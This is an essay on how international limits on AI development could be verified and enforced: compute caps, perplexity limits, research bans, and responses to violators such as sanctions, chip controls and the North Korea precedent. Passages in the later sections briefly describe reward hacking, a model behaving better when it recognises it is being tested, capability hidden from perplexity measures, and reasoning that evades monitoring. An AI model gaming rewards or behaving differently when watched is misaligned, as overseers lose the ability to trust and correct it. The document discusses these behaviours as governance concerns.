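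The pledge would have to specify which computation counts. If attempts make up 80% of a run's computation, a cap of 10^26 FLOP that covered only the adjustments to the weights would let a developer use 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total. California's law counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, and the European act counts computation used to generate training data. Counting such work is more sensible, but it means that inspectors have to find out how a model's output was used. A company could save its chatbot's answers to customers and train a new model on the best of them a month later, even though the work was ordinary inference when the sensors recorded it.

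Saved records are also less helpful for checking reinforcement learning. Shavit suggests that developers commit to their training data before a run begins, to make forgery harder, but here the model generates the data during the run. The developer could instead hash each batch of attempts as it was produced. Inspectors could then rerun a sample of the attempts, if the developer had also recorded the random choices used to generate them.

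An inspector with only a power meter would have struggled to confirm OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026. Chips running a model on programming tasks would have drawn about the same power whether OpenAI was testing a product or collecting the model's attempts for the next round of training. The inspector would also have needed to track where the output went and check that the chips received no new weights.

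## Whether limiting compute would prevent superintelligence

If inspectors could see exactly what every AI chip in the world was doing, they could enforce any cap on the computation used to train a model. But that wouldn't cap how capable the model is, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation.

The most widely used threshold, 10^26 FLOP, already misses many leading models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and often much less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. A pledge to stay below 10^26 FLOP would therefore have done little to constrain Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer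 might be able to remain at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run. Since June, Anthropic has wanted lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP.

### How fast the need for compute falls

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. It can come from a better network design, cleaner data, or a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, the rate underlying MIRI's draft treaty, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later.

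Other estimates are higher. Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched the capability of earlier ones with less training compute. The yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but the paper calls this method "quite unreliable" because it had so little data. Some of the spread may come from small models that learned from the output of larger ones. These models look very efficient because the compute used to train the larger models isn't counted.

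If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls a hundredfold in log(100) ÷ log(g) years. The table applies this to a model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today. The last column shows when 16 H100s, the largest cluster MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could train an equally capable model in one year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
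|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

A government could keep lowering the cap on compute to hold capability constant, but many ordinary research projects would eventually need permission. Barnett expects that continued progress would eventually make limits on compute unworkable, for example by making it possible to train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer graphics card.

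A fixed cap would still slow developers down. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms triple what developers can do with a given amount of compute each year. Together, these have the same effect as a twelvefold yearly increase in compute. Under a cap, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, which would reduce the number of doublings per year by a little more than half.

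The number of chips also keeps growing during a pause unless governments restrict production. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to a pause. As each country's stock of compute grows, a secret project needs less time to catch up with the most advanced AI from before the pause, so the other country has less time to respond. In the paper's numerical example, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, but they illustrate why an agreement that works at first may need stronger inspections later.

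These rates differ from the rate at which AI gets cheaper for customers. The cost of training also falls because chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to Scher and Thiergart. The price of running a finished model depends on its size, how efficiently the seller uses its chips, and competition. A company can therefore halve its prices without reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous system.

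### What happens when AI does the research

Algorithmic progress comes from having ideas, writing code and running experiments, and AI systems now do part of this work. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers at AI companies 1.6 times as fast but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work, and researchers also have to wait for experiments, which need chips. The speed-up is probably larger by now.

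Suppose a research project spends half its time on engineering and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the engineering 1.6 times as fast, the project becomes only 1.23 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would only double its speed. If a treaty then halved the compute available for experiments, the waiting would take twice as long, and the project would return to its original pace even with the engineering taking no time.

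The main reason to think that limits on compute would also slow algorithmic progress is that some algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this with evidence from the history of language models. Most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes, the switch to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and data. Both save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. Part of the measured progress may therefore have come from larger runs rather than a steady stream of better ideas, and progress might slow if runs stopped growing.

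However, many useful ideas need very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites earlier work by Barnett reporting that about half of the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than 8 H100s to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s can do that much computation in under four days. Many ideas stop working at scale, so researchers do need larger experiments to find the ones that still work. A treaty that capped only the largest run would leave plenty of chips for those experiments, so slowing research would also require a limit on total compute.

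Nobody outside the companies knows how much the shortage of compute holds research back, and recent data do not settle it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that a measure of OpenAI's progress in pretraining has improved about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 until then. Help from AI might explain that, but so might larger runs or better data. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that help from AI explains Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025, because OpenAI's progress sped up by about the same factor as Anthropic's in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be much help. OpenAI had begun using reinforcement learning on a large scale that year, and Anthropic may have made the same change later.

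### Training across distant sites

A cap on cluster size also assumes that a large training run needs a large site. Developers can already split a run across sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, in several data centres at once. This helps companies that cannot get enough electricity in one place, but each site is still so large that inspectors would have little trouble finding it.

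Smaller groups have trained models over the ordinary internet. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the sites average their changes. Averaging every hundred steps instead of after every step reduces the data they send to about a hundredth. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model usually learns a little less from each FLOP.

Training a model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token of text. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using chips on three continents. This took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The chips spent about 83% of their time computing and lost most of the rest to communication. Covenant-72B, one of the largest models of 2026 trained on widely separated chips, has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion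 tokens. Its training took nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but about 200 times less than 10^26.

Decentralised training could get around a low cap more easily than a high one. At 83% efficiency, six hidden sites with 16 H100s each could together reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, in a year. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take about 600 sites and nearly 10,000 chips. In the simplest version, each site must also hold the whole model, and 16 H100s have enough memory to train a model with perhaps 80 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. Better methods might split a model between sites, so Scher suggests that an agreement might ban research on decentralised training.

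### More capability without a large new run

Developers can also make a model more capable after pretraining, by using reinforcement learning or by letting it compute for longer when it answers. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

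The cause isn't entirely clear, because companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time. Epoch AI found no speed-up on one programming test, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. This is some evidence that the gains are largest on the kinds of tasks companies train models for.

Extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a computer can recognise a correct solution, then 30 independent attempts give a 96% chance of solving it. This takes more chips, but not a new model. A developer could also run thousands of copies of the model on different parts of a research project. A cap on training would not prevent either use, and inspectors would see only inference.

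In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much capability comes from outside pretraining. Among openly available reasoning models with equally good pretraining, newer ones still scored higher, improving about 52% as fast as the best open models overall (95% range 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies, freezing pretraining quality would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially because companies would put more effort into later training if a rule blocked everything else.

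Even if a pledge counted later training towards its FLOP limit, nobody knows how much later training a developer would need to turn today's models into superintelligence. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably find ways to build something smarter.

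### Restricting and inspecting research

If better methods can make superintelligence possible under a cap on compute, a lasting halt has to slow research into those methods. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict such research. Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 ways governments could verify compliance or prevent the research, but does not settle exactly which research to ban.

| Target | Examples | Main weakness |
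|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, spying, search warrants, sting operations | Research needs few chips and leaves few traces |
| Declared AI companies | Resident auditors, automated review of code, signed statements from staff | Researchers could do forbidden work elsewhere |
| Monitored chips | Review of training code, screening of what models produce | Inspectors see only the chips they know about |
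| Spread of knowledge and models | Better security, limits on models that can do AI research | Algorithmic secrets are small and easy to leak |

The number of people to watch is manageable for now. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could plausibly advance the frontier, though a very broad definition would include tens of millions of software engineers and chip company employees. Most would probably obey a law against this research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because investors would leave and few people would risk prison.

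Scher trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most to detect secret projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so.

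Declared companies could have full-time inspectors, as American nuclear power plants have had since 1978. An AI system could also read all their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets better than having a person read it. Inspectors would then have to check that the system had received all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Several employees from different departments could also sign regular statements that no forbidden work was happening. These statements would be cheap but would not stop a determined cheat.

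Inspectors reviewing the code for every large training run on monitored chips, looking for unfamiliar methods, would be a particularly useful check. Someone might develop a better algorithm on a few hidden chips but would then want a large cluster to make full use of it. If inspectors controlled all the large clusters, they could catch the algorithm there. This would not help if the hidden chips were enough to build superintelligence by themselves, and algorithmic progress makes that more likely every year.

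Automated research would make hidden chips even more dangerous. A secret project now needs both chips and skilled people, who might reveal it, but once AI systems can do the research, it would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher therefore thinks the hardest problem is data centres that inspectors don't know about, and suggests stopping developers from creating or releasing models that can automate AI research. One proposed rule would limit code to 5% of a model's training data. AI companies would probably oppose it strongly, because they earn much of their revenue from programming tools.

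These measures would also restrict legitimate researchers. Some would have to register their plans, submit papers for approval before publication, install monitoring software on their work computers, or work in secure rooms without their phones. The closest precedent is American nuclear secrecy, under which information about weapon design is classified as soon as someone thinks of it. But AI research has far more civilian uses, and a student working on a faster medical model might not know whether the method also counted as a forbidden improvement to general-purpose AI.

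If 20,000 researchers took a lie-detector test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest people, about 1,000 innocent researchers would come under suspicion. Scher lists such tests as an option but accepts that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable. Scher also warns that governments could use the more intrusive methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, which is a reason to set them up first. The most intrusive methods would need supervision by independent courts, which some of the countries that would have to join do not have.

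### Perplexity as a limit

Developers could limit a measure of a model's performance instead of the resources that go into it. OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes the case for it. As a model reads text it has not seen before, it assigns a probability p to each token that actually comes next. The average of −ln p is the log-perplexity, or loss, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Lower scores mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39.

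A limit on perplexity does not go out of date as pretraining becomes more efficient, because it restricts how well a model predicts text, however much compute was used to train it. Inspectors can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, so they could stop a developer before it turned a strong pretrained model into an agent. Perplexity also saturates more slowly than ordinary tests, on which many models now get nearly everything right.

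Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that would hold until monitoring reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At the rate of decline Cotra and Denain measured, about 0.156 a year, OpenAI would enter that range within two and a half to four months.

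Scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes each token easier to predict. If a passage has a total loss of 1,000, a model scores 1.0 if it splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and 0.8 if it splits it into 1,250. Inspectors could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same private text. Even for a single company, the graph may mislead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the apparent acceleration is an artefact of the measurement.

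*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a model that gives the right answer a 51% probability every time is always correct, but has a loss of 0.67. A model that gives the right answer a 90% probability on nine questions out of ten and 10% on the other gets one in ten wrong, but has a loss of only 0.33. A developer could therefore make a capable model look weaker by lowering its confidence, though an auditor who knew the trick could probably reverse it.

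### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

It misses what happens after pretraining. The table uses OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as reported by 机器之心.

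| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The missing upper bound is the serious problem for a pledge not to build superintelligence, because a model could stay within the limit and still be superintelligent.

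Companies could also get around the limit by making a model look worse than it is, the reverse of how they usually cheat on tests. Customers do not pay for low loss, and small changes to the last part of pretraining could raise a model's loss without making the finished product less useful. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A low score on a broad test of finished models would be harder to fake, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the one it had.

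Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be less safe. A flaw in how a company scores a model's attempts can train the model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would outside a test.

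Models with stronger pretraining also pose a risk, because they can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges this but thinks the AI systems doing the monitoring can improve too. Anthropic has recently made rapid progress in pretraining, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome, as does every other company that might propose a measure.

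Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators inside the companies would check the figures for unreleased models. These additions would cover more of the ways capability can grow. A finished model's score comes too late to prevent that model from being built, so a pledge not to build superintelligence would need limits far enough below the dangerous level that a developer could exceed one and still have time to stop.

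Larsen and colleagues agree with much of this criticism but would still welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. Once it lapsed, or one company broke it, a company could put all its unused improvements into its next model at once, and thieves might steal them before then. They would therefore limit both the models and research on pretraining algorithms.

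## What could be done about a violator or a holdout

Inspectors may find somebody breaking a pledge, whether it limits computation, perplexity or research. Most work on monitoring does not cover how to respond. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection. Scher and Thiergart also left enforcement out of their study.

Detecting breaches deters nobody if no consequences follow, and governments sometimes choose not to act on what they know. According to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration held back from imposing new sanctions or export controls on China over cyberespionage in 2025 because it feared upsetting a trade truce. In the earlier formula for when keeping a pledge is worthwhile, p should therefore be the probability that a breach is detected and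 then stopped or punished. If inspectors notice 80% of breaches and governments act in time on a quarter of those, p is 20%, far below the 60% required in the example without a penalty.

### Acting before the run ends

To stop a forbidden training run, a response has to arrive before the violator finishes. Counting from the start of the run, this means that

time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act < length of the run.

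Suppose a violator puts 50,000 H100s to work on one model. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A rival government notices the site on day 30, then needs 25 days to confirm what the chips are doing, 20 to agree on a response with its allies, and 15 to carry it out. It stops the run on day 90, with ten days to spare. These durations are invented, but in this example a ten-day delay at any one step would use up the margin.

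| Change to the example | Response complete | Run would end | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 90 | Day 100 | 10 days |
| The government notices 15 days later | Day 105 | Day 100 | 5 days too late |
| Confirmation takes 5 days | Day 70 | Day 100 | 30 days |
| The government notices 60 days before the run starts | Day 0 | Day 100 | 100 days |
| The violator has twice as many chips | Day 90 | Day 50 | 40 days too late |
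| Methods are three times as efficient | Day 90 | Day 33 | 57 days too late |

Noticing the preparations helps most, as the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 also suggested. The last row is the most worrying because a single year of algorithmic progress might triple efficiency, so a response that was fast enough when the parties signed could be far too slow a year later.

Even ten days is less time than it seems, because developers save copies of a model throughout training. A copy from day 90 would have had nine-tenths of the computation and might be nearly as capable as the finished model. If the rival government only cut off the site's electricity, the violator could take the copy away on a portable drive and finish training it elsewhere.

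Gan considers a different response, in which the country that kept its promise restarts its own research. It keeps its lead only if it detects the breach and restarts before the violator catches up. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two years, because both countries keep acquiring chips. A country that needs four months to detect a breach and five to restart would keep its lead if the breach came at the beginning of the pause, but not if it came a year later. Gan suggests response deadlines that tighten over time, an earlier scheduled end to the pause, or extra safeguards. Restarting would also add a second project, which is a drawback for anyone who fears superintelligence no matter who builds it.

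### What each response would cost

A government can deal with a company on its own soil much more easily than with another government. Police can seize the company's computers, and the bills in London and Washington would add long prison sentences. But other countries also need to believe that the rules were enforced, and a government might announce that it had shut down a forbidden project while secretly keeping the model. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover how the United States and China would each check the other's domestic enforcement.

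If the violator rents its chips, the quickest response is for the cloud company to close its account, which takes minutes and costs little beyond lost revenue. This would not affect a developer that owns its data centres, or a state.

Cutting off the supply of new chips works much more slowly, because the chips doing the forbidden training are already installed and the cutoff affects the next run. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It estimates that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would widen the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If so, a Chinese project with a fixed share of the country's computing power would take about twice as long.

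Sanctions and trade restrictions are also slow, and the target can retaliate. In 2025 Washington restricted exports to China of chip design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics, to gain leverage in negotiations. China had restricted rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the dispute ended in June of that year when China agreed to license rare earth exports, and the United States lifted its new controls and allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips. The economic pressure therefore ended with China able to buy more AI chips. Asia Society's *rethinking the small yard high fence* calls the result a "two-way leverage contest".

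A complete break would cost far more. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, the political scientist McFaul (2026) estimates that it would cost the American economy more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone would accept that loss without much hesitation, but one that only suspected a breach probably would not.

Economic pressure may be more useful for getting a holdout to sign than for stopping a run. *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The subtitle implies that Washington would ease or forgo this pressure on trade in exchange for a slower pace on both sides.

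How much a threat of throttling would influence China depends on how many chips China can make itself. If its production grows slowly, Rhodium Group expects the United States to have 17 times as much computing power as China in 2030 under strict controls, and 5 times as much under a more transactional policy. If production grows quickly, the figures are 5 times and 3 times. Assuming the American total stays the same, strict controls would therefore reduce China's computing power by about 70% in the first case but only 40% in the second. China already seems to be preparing to do without American chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says it has ordered few H200s while it builds its own supply, though he thinks it is probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A threat of throttling would therefore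 have more influence now than later, when China can make more of its own chips.

*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) opposes bargaining of this kind and argues for keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest. A social media account linked to Chinese state television had warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain China, and an explicit threat would seem to confirm that warning. But it is hard to imagine separating the two completely, because chips are both the main object of the trade dispute and the main thing inspectors would count. Any serious agreement to limit AI would have to address chip exports somehow.

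Inspections on demand can shorten the wait for confirmation, though they do not stop a run by themselves. MIRI's draft treaty would allow challenge inspections within 24 hours of a credible concern. In the example above, cutting the time to confirmation from 25 days to 5 tripled the margin. The drawback is that the inspected country has to show foreigners a sensitive site, and it may turn out to be innocent. An agreement could also treat a refusal as a breach, so that a violator could not gain weeks by disputing the inspection.

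The last resort is force. In a post about members that cheat, the MIRI Technical Governance Team imagines leaders threatening to destroy a country's means of building superintelligence unless it can prove it has stopped, which the team calls "verification at gunpoint". As steps between sanctions and military strikes, the draft treaty provides for cyberattacks and for seizing or disabling hardware.

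This threat might be believable against a small country, but against the United States or China it risks nuclear war, which is also the main weakness of deterrence by sabotage. MIRI argues that leaders who expected extinction would accept that risk. But the violator probably does not expect extinction, or it would not be building a superintelligence, and it may doubt that anyone else does. For the threat to work, governments would have to convince their rivals, long before a crisis, that they fear extinction themselves.

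### A coalition that controls the chips

A holdout has broken no promise and has no obligation to accept inspections. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues in another post that an agreement can still succeed if its members control the supply of chips. Members would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement and would deny them remote access to data centres. The chips those countries already had would gradually fail. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services, so that companies could not profit by moving to a country without limits. The ban on funding or teaching forbidden research would apply to members' citizens abroad, and researchers who moved to continue such research would risk arrest.

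As an incentive to join, members could also use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for work such as medical research, and richer members would share the costs of monitoring with poorer ones. Countries with large stocks of chips matter most, and the team expects most of them to depend heavily enough on trade with the United States or China for economic incentives to work.

This argument is strong against most countries because so few companies can make advanced chips. But a holdout could also be a criminal group. One reader asked the team what would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which has plenty of money and smuggling experience. A team member answered that governments would treat stopping a cartel like other efforts to keep dangerous weapons from criminals, and that few people have the necessary skills.

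The team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring in the member countries. Ten thousand H100s would take about ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP, which might leave time for a response, but half a million in one place would take only six days. The team expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out, but more efficient training methods could easily outweigh this. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year while the compute needed fell threefold, the stock's useful capacity would still grow 2.7 times a year. Restrictions on research therefore matter as much for holdouts and hidden chips as for declared developers.

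China would be the hardest holdout to constrain because it has its own chip designers and factories. MIRI's plan assumes that China joins, and the team says that the United States and China "would necessarily be key players". If China stayed out, Rhodium Group's forecasts suggest that even under strict controls, the United States would have only 5 to 17 times as much computing power as China in 2030. Scher and Thiergart think verification and enforcement should make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

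If the coalition stopped at the most capable model its own chips could train, and China had a fifth as much computing power, China could match that model once training methods became five times as efficient. That would take about a year and a half if efficiency tripled each year. With a seventeenth as much computing power, China would need about two years and seven months. It could get there sooner by adding chips or training for longer. Chip controls could delay China by long enough to matter, but an agreement meant to last decades would still need China to sign it.

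The coalition would also have to hold together. Japan and the Netherlands both make chipmaking machines that a holdout would need. The United States agreed joint controls on this equipment with both countries. War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy outlet, describes the controls as a success that took persistent diplomacy, but neither country ever matched every part of the American rules.

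### What North Korea got away with

The closest precedent for such a coalition is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors measure the material and use seals and cameras to check that none goes missing. In return, members can get help with civilian nuclear power.

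The agency builds the timing condition into its inspections. It aims to detect missing plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month if the material is ready for use, and within about three months if a state would first have to extract it from spent fuel. These goals roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb. An AI agreement could likewise base its inspection intervals on the shortest run that would break the limit.

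North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors start work until 1992. Within months they found evidence that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites in early 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision, and a deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003.

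The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had served the rest in 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which imposed no penalty. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later. North Korea now has dozens of warheads.

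Inspectors raised the alarm about North Korea's plutonium 14 years before its first nuclear test, and their later expulsion was public knowledge. The response failed because other governments had no good options. War would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. For uranium enrichment, detection failed as well as the response. Outsiders did not know how far enrichment had advanced until 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges.

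Governments might have only weeks to respond to a forbidden training run, whereas they had years with North Korea's nuclear program. They could save time by agreeing on some responses in advance, such as automatically stopping chip deliveries to a member on the day it expels its inspectors. MIRI's draft also covers withdrawal, the gap that North Korea used. A country that left would lose its large clusters and would still face action if it then tried to build superintelligence.

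Iran has faced harsher treatment, although it remained in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Saboteurs repeatedly attacked its nuclear programme, and Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. Such attacks would be harder to repeat against the United States or China, the countries most able to build superintelligence, because they could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have. Each can also veto any Security Council resolution against it.

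### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI safety in 2026 after a two-year break. At a September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (in Trump's sense of the term) on risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other.

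Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) in Paris on 9 November. The governments were those of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

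The signatories promised to work towards common methods for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers committed to mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training, and governments committed to confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration describes verification as an urgent priority and calls for independent evaluation, but it sets no limit on how capable a model may become or how much computation may go into one. It also doesn't mention tracking chips, although Japan and the Netherlands could contribute a lot to this.

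Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two sides gave different accounts. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), the report from China's state news agency, does not mention a military agreement. It says that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

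BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) also reports an agreement on safety guardrails but does not specify any. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. That understanding would restrict one use of AI, so a country could comply with it while building a superintelligence.

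None of these agreements limits the development of AI, so there is nothing yet for inspectors to check. The incident channel could still save time in a crisis. A government that spotted a suspicious data centre could ask about it directly and might get an answer within hours, though it would have no way to confirm the answer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle.
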